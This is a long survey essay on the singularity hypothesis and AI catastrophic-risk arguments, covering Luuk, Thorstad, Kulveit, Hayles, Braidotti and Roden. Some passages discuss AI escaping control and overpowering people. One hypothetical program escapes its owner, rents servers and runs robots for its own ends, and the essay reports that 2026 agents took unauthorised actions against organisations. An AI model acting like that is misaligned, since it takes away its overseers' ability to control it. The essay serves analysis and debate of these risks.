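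Nordhaus reasoned that an approaching singularity should show up early in economic statistics. For example, productivity growth should rise, and owners of capital, especially computers and software, should receive a growing share of national income. Most of his tests were negative. A few indicators, including capital's share of income, were moving in the predicted direction, but so slowly that the threshold for a singularity appeared to be many decades away. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

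Nordhaus's data come from before ChatGPT, so they cannot show what language models have done to the economy. Newer data would still have the weakness that Yudkowsky saw in world output as a measure, because if adoption is slow, an intelligence explosion inside one company might not show up in economic statistics until its products reached the market. Nordhaus's method therefore works well for a gradual economic singularity but poorly for the sudden kind that Bostrom feared.

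### Intelligence without knowledge or access

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) tries to calculate how much intelligence alone can achieve. It breaks a fast takeoff that ends in catastrophe into six conditions. A superintelligent system must exist. It must know enough to cause a catastrophe or quickly learn enough. It must quickly turn its knowledge into control of something dangerous, and that knowledge and control together must be enough for a catastrophe. Finally, the system must be misused or have harmful goals. Only the first condition is purely a matter of intelligence.

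Luuk then models research as a series of experiments. Intelligence, β, is the probability that a system identifies the best available experiment. Otherwise it chooses at random, and r is the share of candidate experiments that would be productive. The chance of choosing a productive one is

π = β + (1 − β) × r

Suppose only 1 per cent of the candidates are productive. A system with a β of 0.1 chooses a productive one 10.9 per cent of the time, and a system with a β of 0.9 does so 90.1 per cent of the time, so it makes progress about eight times as fast. If half of the candidates are productive, the advantage falls to 1.7 times. The advantage cannot exceed the ratio of the two values of β, which is 9 here.

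In Luuk's simulations, even a system that chose experiments perfectly took about 95 times as long when each experiment took 100 times as long. When some steps needed slow authorisation, the better system's advantage in digital research fell from a factor of 8.6 to 2.8, because intelligence could not shorten the wait.

The ceiling on the advantage is less informative than it looks because it depends on Luuk's assumed baseline of 0.1. A baseline of 0.0009 would raise the ceiling from 9 to 1,000, and nobody has measured β for human scientists. Better researchers also do more than pick from a list. They can design one experiment to answer ten questions, or find the answer in data someone else has already collected. The result about waiting times is more convincing, at least for research that needs physical experiments. Luuk acknowledges that waiting times offer much less protection in purely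 digital fields, where tests take little time.

### What each argument about catastrophic risk requires

Some arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe rely on the singularity hypothesis much more than others. The catastrophes themselves also differ. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes between human extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future, which could happen even if everyone stayed alive and well fed.

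| Argument | Runaway growth | Superintelligence | One dominant system | Other main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive advantage | yes, in Bostrom's version | yes | yes | goals that conflict with ours |
| Misaligned systems during continuous progress | no, but it would leave less time to respond | no | no | harmful goals that testing misses, and wide access |
| Gradual disempowerment | no | no | no | AI that replaces people in most important roles |
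| Accumulating harms | no | no | no | damage that builds up faster than societies repair it |
| Misuse | no | no | no | a dangerous ability and someone willing to use it |

Bostrom's argument depends most on an explosion. He adds two premises about goals. The orthogonality thesis holds that a system of almost any intelligence could have almost any goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that many different goals give a system reason to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. Neither thesis depends on growth in capability, but the system's ability to defeat all opposition does.

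Suppose the leading project is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If capability doubles every year, the leader is only about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If capability rises a thousandfold in a year, the same lead makes it about 32 times as capable. Slower growth therefore removes most of the reason to expect one system to dominate. A country that owned most of the world's chips might still gain a decisive advantage, but self-improvement would have little to do with it.

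Misaligned systems could be dangerous even if none of them is dominant. Thorstad discusses a version of this argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which relies on fairly ordinary abilities such as hacking, making money, influencing people and coordinating. Many systems could have these abilities at once, and companies could deploy them widely before noticing a shared fault in their goals. Progress need not be sudden for this to happen. The AI Futures Project, whose own forecast is continuous, compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but still dangerous to ski.

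The main dispute is whether people can control systems whose goals they can't verify. Narayanan and Kapoor think they can, using auditing, monitoring and limits on access, and say that this does not even seem particularly hard. The AI Futures Project agrees that such methods help with systems near human level, but doubts that they would work against much more capable ones. It points out that intelligence agencies do not rely on computer security alone, but also check whether their own staff are working for the enemy. In 2026, AI agents took unauthorised actions against real organisations without any intelligence explosion. These incidents are evidence against the claim that control is easy, but they do not come close to showing that such systems could permanently disempower humanity.

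*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a catastrophe that requires neither a sudden jump in AI capability nor a hostile AI. Governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they need them as workers, soldiers, taxpayers and customers. If AI systems took over most of these roles, institutions would have less reason to respond to human wishes. For example, a state that taxed data centres instead of wages would not have to care whether its citizens were healthy enough to work. Each replacement could look sensible to whoever makes it, because refusing would mean losing to a competitor.

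This argument assumes AI that is good and cheap enough to replace people. That is a strong assumption, but a different one from assuming an intelligence explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute it, since they expect people to move into supervising AI. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that handing over decisions is not yet a permanent loss of influence, because people may keep the right and the means to take them back. Kulveit and colleagues therefore have to show that voters and governments would lose those means before they noticed the danger. Slow progress might make that more likely, by giving institutions time to become dependent on AI without a crisis that alarms the public.

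In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that AI poses an "accumulative" risk, which starts from harms many people already worry about, including manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption. Each harm weakens institutions a little and makes the others harder to repair, until a shock that a healthy society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. This argument uses none of the singularity hypothesis's premises. Its weak point is irreversibility, since societies have recovered from wars, plagues and depressions, and the argument has to explain why they would not recover this time.

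Misuse requires even less capability, because a group that wants to make a biological weapon or shut down a power grid would need help only with the steps it cannot manage alone. The AI system could be worse than people at everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers can't build a model that is both useful and impossible to misuse, so society should strengthen its defences elsewhere. For fraudulent emails, they recommend better filters and safer browsers. This approach is sensible for everyday attacks that do limited damage, but it is less reassuring when a single successful attack could be catastrophic.

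### How far Thorstad's inference reaches

Thorstad concludes that doubts about the singularity hypothesis should weaken the case for existential risk from AI. Slower growth would give rival projects and governments more time, and systems without superhuman powers would find it harder to destroy humanity. He notes that even an attempt to kill everyone with all existing nuclear weapons would probably fail. He also thinks that more distant threats give people less reason to act now, because safety research on today's systems may not apply to later ones.

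The size of the reduction depends on how dangerous AI would be without an explosion. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent if there is an explosion, and then lowers the chance of an explosion from 50 per cent to 5 per cent.

| Chance of catastrophe without an explosion | Total risk before | Total risk after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 10 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 4 per cent | 12 per cent | 4.8 per cent |
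| 15 per cent | 17.5 per cent | 15.3 per cent |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate whose views Thorstad's argument should change. Someone whose fears come almost entirely from Bostrom should become much less worried, but someone who mainly fears misuse or gradual disempowerment has little reason to change their mind. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the whole calculation because they think nobody has a sound basis for such probabilities. There are no similar past events to count, as there are for car accidents, and no precise model, as there is for poker. The AI Futures Project replies that forecasters face much the same problem with nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 per cent, yet few people would tell governments to ignore the danger.

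Thorstad is right that the other arguments need more support to establish a risk of extinction. His comparison with nuclear weapons is a good test for any account in which AI kills everyone. It has less force against gradual disempowerment, in which people could lose control of the future without anyone dying.

Thorstad's point about distance is his weakest. The singularity hypothesis describes what happens once machines can take over their own improvement, and he grants for the sake of argument that they may approach human intelligence. So denying the explosion does not postpone the arrival of systems near human level. Several of the arguments require nothing more capable than that, and some require much less. Even if the danger were decades away, early work could be worthwhile. The AI Futures Project argues this by analogy with antibiotic resistance, which would be easier to manage now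 if doctors had prescribed more carefully decades ago.

El Louadi takes the inference much further than Thorstad. He treats existential risk as a chain that runs from an intelligence explosion through superintelligence to lethal misalignment, finds no evidence for any of the links, and concludes that the thesis is an ideological distraction. But refuting that chain would rule out only the risks that depend on it. El Louadi's own list of real, observable dangers includes lost jobs and the concentration of computing power in four companies. Kulveit and colleagues start from similar developments, and their argument could succeed even if he is right that there will be no intelligence explosion.

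## The posthumanist objection to measuring AI against the human

Supporters and critics of the singularity claim mostly measure AI against humans. Even Narayanan and Kapoor ask how AI compares with trained people. Critical posthumanists, a loose group of philosophers and literary scholars, question that standard. They go further than Walsh, who complained that writers on the singularity rarely say which human a machine has to beat. They think no choice of human would give a neutral standard.

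### Two meanings of "posthuman"

Transhumanists also talk about posthumans, which causes a lot of confusion. They want to use technology to lengthen life, raise intelligence and perhaps free the mind from the body, and they call what people would then become "posthuman". *A critical realist critique of Rosi Braidotti's Posthumanism* (Carrigan and Porpora, 2021) quotes Bostrom's statement that transhumanism "has roots in secular humanist thinking". In his account, transhumanists add medicine and technology to older ways of improving people, such as education, and give up the assumption that the human condition can never really change.

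Ferrando, in *The Posthuman*, calls transhumanism an "ultra-humanism" and counts Kurzweil's singularity among its currents. Critical posthumanism grew out of postmodern philosophy. Herbrechter explains in *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism* that "trans-" means going beyond the human, while the "post-" in critical posthumanism applies to humanism, the tradition that treats people as exceptional. Critical posthumanists therefore aren't calling for anyone to replace or upgrade human beings.

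Suppose a surgeon could implant a device that doubles a person's memory. A transhumanist would see this as a step beyond the human. A critical posthumanist would point out that people have extended their memories with writing for thousands of years, and ask why remembering more should count as an improvement.

### How information lost its body

The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles wrote the best-known history of the idea that a mind could exist without a body. *How We Became Posthuman* (Hayles, 1999) traces the idea to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The field's founders, including von Neumann, Norbert Wiener and Claude Shannon, met at Macy Foundation conferences in the 1940s and 1950s. They came to see people mainly as information-processing systems, essentially similar to intelligent machines.

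Shannon, who worked at Bell Laboratories, had published a mathematical definition of information in 1948. The information in an event s depends only on its probability, p:

I(s) = −log₂ p(s)

If it rains in a desert town one day in ten, a message that it rained carries about 3.3 bits of information, and a message that it stayed dry carries about 0.15. These figures are the same whether the message arrives as ink on paper or as pulses in a wire, and whether the reader is a farmer whose crop is dying or a bored clerk.

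The British researcher Donald MacKay proposed defining information by the change a message makes in the receiver's mind, which would have distinguished the farmer from the clerk. But nobody could measure such changes, and engineers needed a quantity they could calculate. Shannon's definition became the standard, although he often warned that it applied only to certain technical problems.

Hayles accepts the mathematics but objects to the later belief that information is a separate thing, more essential than the matter that carries it. Wiener suggested in the 1950s that a human being could in theory be telegraphed. Hayles calls this kind of reasoning the "Platonic backhand", in which a theorist draws a simple abstraction from a complicated world, then treats the abstraction as the original and the world as a messy copy. The same can happen with intelligence when researchers combine many test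 results into one useful score, and people then treat the score as the real thing and actual skills as its by-products.

She finds a similar abstraction in Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with two hidden parties and tries to work out which is the human. Since only the words count, the test excludes bodies from the start and reduces thinking to the manipulation of symbols. Turing's paper began with a version in which the judge tries to tell a man from a woman. Hayles thinks readers should have taken that version more seriously, because it separates the person at the keyboard from the person the words represent, and accepting that separation already means accepting much of an answer to what a thinker is.

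### Moravec's robot surgeon

Hayles's main target is a scenario by the roboticist Hans Moravec. In it, a robot surgeon removes a patient's brain layer by layer, copying the information in each layer into a computer. By the end, the skull is empty and the patient wakes up in the machine with the same mind as before. Hayles writes that her book began when this "roboticist's dream" struck her as a nightmare.

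She rejects it partly because information always needs a medium, so pure information that moves from one body to another is imaginary. She also argues that the human body is the product of a long evolutionary history, which affects thought at every level and which computers don't share. Finally, she thinks the scenario depends on an old idea of the self. In a tradition the political theorist C. B. Macpherson called possessive individualism, each person owns himself and owes society nothing for his abilities. Such a person has a body but is not identical to it, so he can exchange it for a better one. On this reading, Moravec makes a particular kind of human immortal rather than leaving the human behind.

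The need for a medium doesn't by itself rule out moving a mind to a computer, since a song also needs a medium and can still be copied from a vinyl record to a computer file. Hayles needs the stronger claim that a mind is more like digestion, which a file can describe but not carry out. The body's evolutionary history is a good reason to expect that a mind in a computer would differ from the original. It doesn't show that the mind could not exist there, and a defender of Moravec could propose simulating the body as well.

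Hayles's view implies that a disembodied superintelligence could not exist. The system's body would be made of chips, cables, cooling equipment and power stations, and she would expect it to think differently from a creature that gets hungry and dies, so "a person, only much faster" would describe it poorly. But a system doesn't have to resemble a person to be capable or dangerous. Chalmers relied on brain emulation as a route to human-level AI, which only requires the emulation to do the intellectual work of the original. It could do that work even if it were a different person or had no experiences. Hayles's objection therefore weakens the hope of surviving by uploading much more than it weakens the prediction of very capable machines.

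### Cognition outside the head

Hayles also questions whether one person's mind is the right unit to compare with a machine. She draws on Edwin Hutchins's study of navigation on large ships. When a navy vessel's steering system suddenly failed, the navigators had to work out their position with charts and pocket calculators. According to Hutchins, the crew as a whole found a good way to organise the work before any one member recognised it. The skill of finding the ship's position belonged to people, instruments and procedures together.

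Hutchins gives a similar answer to a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. In it, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by looking up symbols in a rule book. Searle concludes that the man doesn't understand Chinese, and that a computer doing the same thing wouldn't either. Hutchins replies that the whole room knows Chinese, although the man doesn't. He adds that modern people outperform cavemen because they have built smarter surroundings, not because they have better brains.

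The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that people must never hand judgement over to computers. Hayles thinks he overestimates how much conscious control people had to begin with, since many decisions already come from systems that nobody fully directs. The ship example is good evidence for her account of how decisions come about, but much weaker evidence about who should be able to overrule them, because a ship's instruments have no goals of their own and a captain can ignore them.

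In *My Mother Was a Computer*, Hayles later kept her commitment to embodiment but wanted to get beyond a simple opposition between bodies and information. In *Bacteria to AI*, Hayles (2025) proposes an "integrated cognitive framework" that covers people, other living things and some computational media, including AI. She blames human arrogance for much of the damage to the planet and wants people to rethink their relations with other "cognizers", living or artificial.

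At least one leading posthumanist grants that machines can have cognition but objects to ranking all cognition on a single scale with people near the top. On this view, a bacterium following a trail of nutrients, a navigator reading a chart and a language model completing a sentence show different kinds of cognition that don't form a ranking. This is a useful corrective, but it leaves open which would prevail if two of them competed for the same resources.

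The book also discusses a future close to the singularity. *N. Katherine Hayles's "Bacteria to AI"* (2025), a short piece about the book's ninety-ninth page, describes how the environmentalist James Lovelock imagined machines that evolve from code they have written themselves and are "entirely free of human commands". Lovelock expected them to be eager for human help in keeping the Earth cool. The biologist Lynn Margulis and her son Dorion Sagan, by contrast, thought our machines had a less bleak future than we do. Lovelock's hopeful outcome depends on the machines needing what people need, and Hayles's emphasis on different bodies is a reason to doubt that they would.

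### Haraway, Braidotti and Ferrando on "the human"

Donna Haraway's essay *A Cyborg Manifesto* (1985) made the cyborg, a hybrid of organism and machine, a central figure in feminist theory. Transhumanists see the cyborg as an improved human, but Haraway used it to describe what people had already become, now that the lines between human and animal and between organism and machine had grown hard to draw. Ferrando summarizes the hybrid as "the origin which has no origin". For example, someone who is alive because of a vaccine and a pacemaker, and who uses a phone to remember appointments, has no purely natural self to go back to.

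Haraway meant the cyborg to weaken oppressive divisions of gender and race. Herbrechter thinks this was liberating for a time, but that companies soon learned to sell hybrid identities as lifestyles. He adds that the heads of large technology companies now like the idea of merging people with machines, and that posthumanist theorists have often failed to notice that they supply these companies with ideas.

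Rosi Braidotti's *Posthuman Critical Theory* (2016) concentrates on who has counted as human. She argues that the "Man" of European philosophy was supposed to represent everyone but was male, white, urban, heterosexual and a full citizen of a recognised state. "Human" is therefore a hierarchical term, which has given some people rights and privileges that others did not get. She also rejects the idea that our species stands above the rest, and any enhancement project that equates a person with the powers of the brain.

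Braidotti is less reliable on superintelligence. She says that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded, promotes links between brains and computers as humanity's next necessary evolutionary step and is optimistic about the growth of computing under capitalism. This is a criticism of transhumanism, and it hardly applies to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which is mostly a warning that machines could escape human control.

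Ferrando's philosophical posthumanism has three components. Post-humanism replaces one model of the human with many ways of being human. Post-anthropocentrism denies our species any automatic priority over others. Post-dualism rejects dividing the world into opposed pairs, such as mind and body or human and machine, in which one side is defined by the supposed inferiority of the other. Ferrando applies all three to AI and regards it as another type of intelligence, neither higher nor lower than the human kind. Marvin Minsky and Moravec, by contrast, took human intelligence as the model for every other kind.

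Ferrando also worries that people could come to treat AI as the new outsider and use the contrast to reassure themselves that they are the real humans. To find out how AI researchers think about these issues, Ferrando and the engineer Kevin Warwick surveyed more than a hundred students and researchers in Warwick's department at the University of Reading in 2010 and 2011. They asked about gender, ethnicity, cyborgs and robots.

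### The argument from the human baseline

None of these four writers sets out the shared argument step by step, but each contributes to it:

1. To call a machine "superhuman" is to compare it with a human standard.
2. The standard is historical, because people's ideas of what is essentially human have changed.
3. It is exclusionary, because it has described a privileged minority as if they were everyone.
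4. It is already technological, because nobody reaches it without language, tools and other people.
5. There is therefore no fixed "human level" for machines to pass.
6. The single line from human to superhuman is therefore a humanist picture, in which a separate, rational individual is the measure of everything else, and not a neutral forecast.

Step 3 is true as history but does little to support step 5. If a legal system once treated women as less than fully human, the obvious conclusion is that it was wrong about women. The injustice is easiest to explain if they were human all along. Braidotti herself reports that many postcolonial critics condemned Europe's record without giving up the basic premises of humanism.

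Step 4 is stronger, because it affects measurement. A person multiplying two ten-digit numbers will do badly without paper, fairly well with paper and perfectly with a calculator. All three results are human performance, so "human level" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tools. This matters more for AI because AI is itself one of the tools, so the standard rises whenever people get better systems.

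### A machine that wins anyway

The argument is weaker when the comparison names a specific task. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, and that result doesn't depend on what philosophers think the essence of humanity is. A forecaster can likewise define superintelligence as a system that beats everybody at nearly all the tasks on a long list. Making the human standard more inclusive doesn't help the argument much. Even if the comparison included everyone whom earlier definitions left out, and let them use any tools except the system under test, the system might still win.

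A forecast of this kind doesn't need to place all abilities on a single scale either. Suppose a person scores 50 for planning and 50 for comforting the sick, and a machine scores 90 and 60. The machine scores higher overall under any weighting without negative weights. If the machine scores 90 and 20 instead, the result depends on the weights. With equal weights, the machine averages 55 and the person 50. If comforting the sick counts for three quarters of the total, the machine averages 37.5 and the person still averages 50.

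The posthumanist objection applies to the second machine but not the first, because calling the second superhuman overall expresses a view about what matters. It also doesn't apply to a prediction about one dangerous skill, because a system that could design a deadly virus would be just as dangerous if no one called it superhuman.

Some scholars in the humanities accept this division of labour. The National Humanities Center's *Contemplating Singularity* (2009) opens by stating that most researchers see no reason in principle why conscious machines could not surpass human intelligence. It then asks how we arrived at the posthuman era and how we should understand it. In the Center's *Comments on* (2009), a reader, Bill Benzon, complained of a bait-and-switch because the essay seemed about to discuss whether machines would eclipse people and then set the question aside. His complaint is fair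 if the essay was meant as a rebuttal, but what such machines would mean is a separate question that can be answered without predicting when they will arrive.

### What posthumanists can say in reply

A posthumanist can answer that choosing the list of tasks brings back the humanist picture. Somebody has to decide that proving theorems belongs on the list and that raising a child, keeping a promise or knowing when to leave a grieving friend alone does not. If the people making the list choose the skills that they and their colleagues are proud of, they are using themselves as the model of the human. Good already makes such a choice when he uses the phrase "intellectual activities".

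This reply works against sweeping statements that AI has surpassed "us". It has less effect on the argument for an intelligence explosion, which requires machines to surpass people in only a few abilities. If machines become better than people at AI research, Good's loop of self-improvement could begin even if they remain very bad at looking after children. Those few abilities matter because the loop requires them, regardless of anyone's idea of human dignity.

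Another reply, based on Hayles's account of distributed cognition, is that a lone person never competes against a lone machine. A language model has learned from text that millions of people wrote, and it runs on equipment that many others maintain. The person it supposedly beats depends on libraries and colleagues. The comparison is therefore between two systems of people and tools, and many people share the credit for a win.

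That seems correct, and it matters for deciding who deserves the profits or the blame. But it changes predictions only if the people in the system continue to contribute. A laboratory and its AI systems produce the same number of improvements in a month however we divide the credit. If the laboratory could remove its human researchers without slowing down, the mixed system would have become a machine system in the sense that matters for an intelligence explosion.

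Herbrechter also doubts forecasting more generally. He writes that the future is by definition unknowable and that people project their fears and desires onto it. He is surely right about much writing on the singularity, but a projection can still be accurate. Unknowability also comes in degrees, and forecasts of tomorrow's weather are usually close even though nobody knows it for certain.

### The critical-realist criticism of Braidotti

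Critical realists hold that the world has a structure that doesn't depend on what people think, and that theorists should keep claims about the world separate from claims about concepts. Carrigan and Porpora accuse Braidotti of mixing the two. She writes, for example, of changing understandings of "the conceptual structure of matter itself". They reply that only our understanding of matter has a conceptual structure, not matter itself. This confusion can make a change in how theorists think look like a change in the things they are thinking about.

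Carrigan and Porpora also accuse Braidotti of what the sociologist Mike Savage calls epochal theorising, or announcing a new age in terms too general for research to test. Braidotti describes her work as empirically grounded, but they find that she mentions real developments only briefly before returning to her concepts. This is awkward for a critic of the singularity, since Kurzweil and Vinge also announced a new age. A critic who rejects their break in history as too vague can't consistently announce a posthuman era without saying how we would recognise one.

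Braidotti considers it progressive to extend legal personhood beyond human beings, and it may be for rivers and forests. But Carrigan and Porpora point out that a company could use the same idea to treat its robots as legal subjects and so protect itself from lawsuits over mass redundancies. American law has long treated corporations as persons, with results that Braidotti would mostly dislike.

The critical-realist distinction also shows where the baseline argument goes wrong. Steps 2 and 3 are about the concept of the human, while step 5 is about what machines can surpass. The concept has changed many times without making anyone better at chess. Braidotti could answer that some facts do depend on concepts, since people whom the law classified as less than human lost property, freedom and sometimes their lives. This is true of a person's status, which other people confer. But most of the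 abilities that forecasters compare depend on the concept only indirectly, in that people who are denied an education learn less.

Carrigan and Porpora also praise Braidotti for keeping an account of human agency when many posthumanists would drop it, and they describe useful research in the posthumanist style, such as the sociologist Deborah Lupton's work on how people come to care about the data that their watches and phones collect. They criticize a way of arguing, and their criticism does little to weaken Hayles's history of cybernetics, which rests on archives and interviews.

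### Which claims about superintelligence have to change

The table separates claims that singularity writers often make together.

| Claim | After the posthumanist objection |
|---|---|
| AI will beat the best people at nearly every task on a stated list | stands |
| AI that improves AI could set off an explosion | stands, since it concerns only skill at AI research |
| A system with harmful goals could overpower people | stands |
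| AI will reach "human level" in a certain year | needs a list of tasks, a group of people and the tools they may use |
| AI is more intelligent than we are, full stop | holds only if AI leads on every ability that counts; otherwise it depends on the weights |
| Uploading would preserve the person | loses the support of the idea that a mind is pure information |
| Superintelligence is the next stage of human evolution | loses its claim to be a neutral description |
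| A more intelligent being deserves to be in charge | loses its support |

Warren McCulloch, one of the founders of cybernetics, made the last of these claims. He said late in life that he saw no reason why machines that could have more fun than people shouldn't "take over, enslave us, quite happily". He reached this view partly because he ranked people very low. Someone who thinks that intelligence entitles humans to rule animals will find it hard to explain why a superintelligence should not rule humans. Posthumanists can avoid this problem because they reject ranking humans above animals or a superintelligence above humans. Their position gives people a reason to resist a superior machine even if they are not its equal.

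Braidotti's criticism also applies to talk of existential risk. She notices that writers began to treat "humanity" as a single unit just when they came to see it as endangered, and she distrusts the "we" who are supposedly all in this together. That "we" is accurate enough if the danger is extinction, since everyone would die, but it leaves out a great deal if the danger is anything less. A superintelligence that obeyed one company or government would be under human control, yet most of the world might have no say in what it did. Calling such a system "aligned with human values" would repeat the mistake Braidotti describes of letting a few people stand for everyone.

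The objection so far concerns the standard people use to judge machines. David Roden, who also calls himself a posthumanist, asks instead whether technology could produce beings so independent of us that no human standard would apply to them.

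## David Roden's disconnection thesis

Vinge expected superhuman intelligence to end human control of the planet and begin a posthuman era. David Roden, a philosopher at the Open University, thinks such an era could begin without an intelligence explosion. *The Disconnection Thesis* (Roden, 2013), his chapter in the *Singularity Hypotheses* volume, defends the weaker claim that technology could alter our descendants so much that they would no longer be human. He calls this claim speculative posthumanism.

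Runaway self-improvement is only one way disconnection might happen, so Thorstad's objections to runaway growth don't affect Roden's claim. Roden believes it mainly because natural selection has already produced new forms of life, including us, and nothing suggests that process has ended. *The King of Weird Futures*, a blog review of his later work, similarly describes it as incredible that humanity could stay essentially unchanged for 10,000 years. That seems right, but a claim about what could happen at some unspecified time is very hard to refute.

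Unlike transhumanists, Roden takes no position on whether posthumans would be better than us. Bostrom defines a posthuman as a being with at least one central capacity, such as cognition or healthy lifespan, far beyond what anyone today could reach without new technology. Roden thinks this definition leaves out beings who lose one ability and gain another. He imagines people who think together in a shared medium without words. If the medium worked well enough, they might stop using language and lose the ability to hold beliefs that a sentence can express. Such people would be very different from us without being clearly superior or inferior to us. In his book *Posthuman Life*, Roden objects to the assumption that our successors will be upgraded or degraded versions of ourselves.

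### Wide humans and wide descent

Roden doubts that there is an essential human property, so he doesn't define posthumans as beings who lack one. He starts from what he calls the Wide Human, the worldwide network of people and the languages, laws, cities and machines they live with. Something is a "wide human" if it depends on this network to keep functioning and contributes to it. A toothbrush, a mobile phone and a pet pig are wide humans. Members of *Homo sapiens* are also "narrow humans".

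Roden's vocabulary reflects the view that tools and culture helped to make our species. Dairy farming, for example, favoured genes that let adults digest milk. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon proposes that early symbols favoured brains that were good at learning language. Roden therefore expects posthumans, if any ever exist, to come from the whole network of people, tools and culture, not from human biology alone.

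"Wide descent" covers anything that part of the network produces by technical means, and anything those descendants produce in turn. If engineers train program A, A designs B, and B designs C, all three programs are our wide descendants, although no person designed C. Children with edited genes, uploaded minds and synthetic organisms would also qualify.

Under the disconnection thesis, a wide descendant is posthuman if and only if it has left the network because of a technical alteration, or descends from something that has. Leaving the network means becoming "feral", or able to function and reproduce outside it. A pet pig that escapes into a forest may become feral in the ordinary sense, but it isn't posthuman, because its escape didn't result from a technical alteration.

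As Roden explains in *Disconnection at the Limit* (Roden, 2018), only agents can disconnect. Without this condition, a discarded phone would count as posthuman. For Roden, an agent needs only some "functional autonomy", roughly the ability to keep itself going by using its surroundings.

### A program that stops needing people

Suppose a company builds a program that writes code for customers. People made it by technical means, so it is a wide descendant in every row of the table.

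| What the program does | Has purposes people did not set | Can persist without people | Posthuman? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries out its owner's tasks on the owner's servers | no | no | no |
| Escapes, sells code for its own ends and rents servers | yes | no | no |
| Runs robots that make its chips and electricity, for its own ends | yes | yes | yes |
| Runs the same robots but obeys its owner | no | yes | unclear |

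The escaped program could do a lot of damage, but it is still a wide human because it depends on chip factories, power stations and customers. Roden judged that the AI of his time failed the test for this reason. Today's systems fail it too, including the agents that acted against real organisations without permission in 2026.

The obedient program is harder to classify. It no longer depends on people, which is enough to count as disconnected under the 2013 definition. In 2018, however, Roden wrote that disconnected beings could acquire purposes of their own, and it is unclear whether a program that never does so would count.

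Read literally, the definition misclassifies some malicious software. A wide human must both depend on the network and contribute to it. A computer virus that steals processing time contributes nothing, so a useful program would become posthuman once someone turned it into a virus. Roden can't intend this, since he requires posthumans to be able to function independently. He could fix the definition by dropping the requirement to contribute, but then the rats in a city's sewers might also be wide humans.

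### Intelligence and degrees of independence

In this scheme, greater intelligence is neither sufficient nor necessary for becoming posthuman. A system could surpass every living scientist and still need technicians to replace its chips, so it would not qualify. A self-copying machine with the abilities of an insect would, if it could sustain itself on sunlight and minerals. Roden thinks beings with less than human abilities are unlikely to disconnect, but he doesn't rule it out.

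Disconnection is also a poor guide to danger. Gradual disempowerment could happen within the network, through machines that still needed people to maintain them. Self-copying machines on a distant moon could disconnect without harming anyone. But disconnection does remove one safeguard, because people could no longer stop a disconnected system by refusing to supply it.

Independence comes in degrees, which makes the thesis hard to apply. Suppose the program's robots make everything it needs except one type of chip, which it buys from a human factory every ten years. The program still depends on people, but this is less clear if it has stored a century's supply. Roden accepts that disconnection could be partial, or so gradual that it takes much longer than a lifetime. He compares it to one species splitting off from another.

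Roden conceded in 2018 that his thesis has no criteria for determining when disconnection occurs. A concept can be useful even if its boundary is vague. Biologists can't name the day on which one species became two, but they do have tests for clear cases, such as whether two populations interbreed. Engineers could supply tests for machines. They could ask how long a system would keep running if people stopped providing parts and power, and whether it could build its own replacement in that time.

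### Whether we are posthuman already

John Danaher, who discussed Roden's book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, places speculative posthumanism between transhumanism and critical posthumanism. It shares transhumanism's interest in altering people through technology. It also shares some of critical posthumanism's doubt about the unified, rational human subject, which technology might eliminate altogether.

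Many critical posthumanists would reject the idea of a future break. Hayles uses "posthuman" to mean the end of a particular conception of the human, an end that has already begun. The philosopher Andy Clark argues that people have always built tools into their thinking, and that to appreciate this is "to cease to believe in any posthuman future".

In *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism* (Roden, 2010), Roden accepts most of their premises but not this conclusion. If technology helped to form human beings, more technology could form something else. Without a fixed human nature, nobody can describe posthumans in advance as beings that lack it, but that doesn't rule out their existence. Roden favours a view of biology on which species have no essences either, yet new species still split off from old ones.

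Roden also thinks that critical posthumanists overstate how much their view changes our picture of ordinary people. Someone who works out a sum on paper does part of the thinking outside the head, but can still check the result and decide what to do with it. Even if people are cyborgs, they may share ways of thinking that depend on public language, which a later technology could replace.

Roden's reply to Clark seems right. A woman with a pacemaker depends on surgeons and battery makers, so she is more closely tied to the network than her ancestors were. When critical posthumanists say that we are already posthuman, they mean that people and machines now depend deeply on each other. Roden uses "posthuman" for beings that no longer have that dependence, so both claims can be true.

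Another objection draws on the philosopher Donald Davidson, who doubted that the idea of a completely uninterpretable way of thinking makes sense. If he was right, a total break between human and posthuman thought may be inconceivable. *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis* (Roden, 2011) replies that this shows at most that someone, not necessarily a human, could interpret posthumans.

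Critical posthumanists could still ask why a network of people, pigs, laws and machines should be named after only one of its parts. By 2018 Roden shared this worry, writing that his arguments threatened to make the Wide Human "another tautological assertion of human privilege".

### What anyone could know beforehand

Roden argues that we can't know in advance what posthumans would be like. His definition doesn't specify what kind of minds or bodies they would have, and many unrelated technologies might produce them. Speculation can't show that such a technology is feasible. As with controlled nuclear fusion, the only sure proof is a working prototype, and by the time someone built one, a disconnection might be about to begin.

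Roden therefore expects any disconnection to be "diachronically emergent", meaning that nobody could infer it from the starting conditions without letting the process that produces it run. He compares this to the work of Boole and Frege, who studied formal languages in the nineteenth century. Programming languages later drew on their work, but nobody at the time could have foreseen its effect on the world. After observing one disconnection, however, people could predict others with similar causes.

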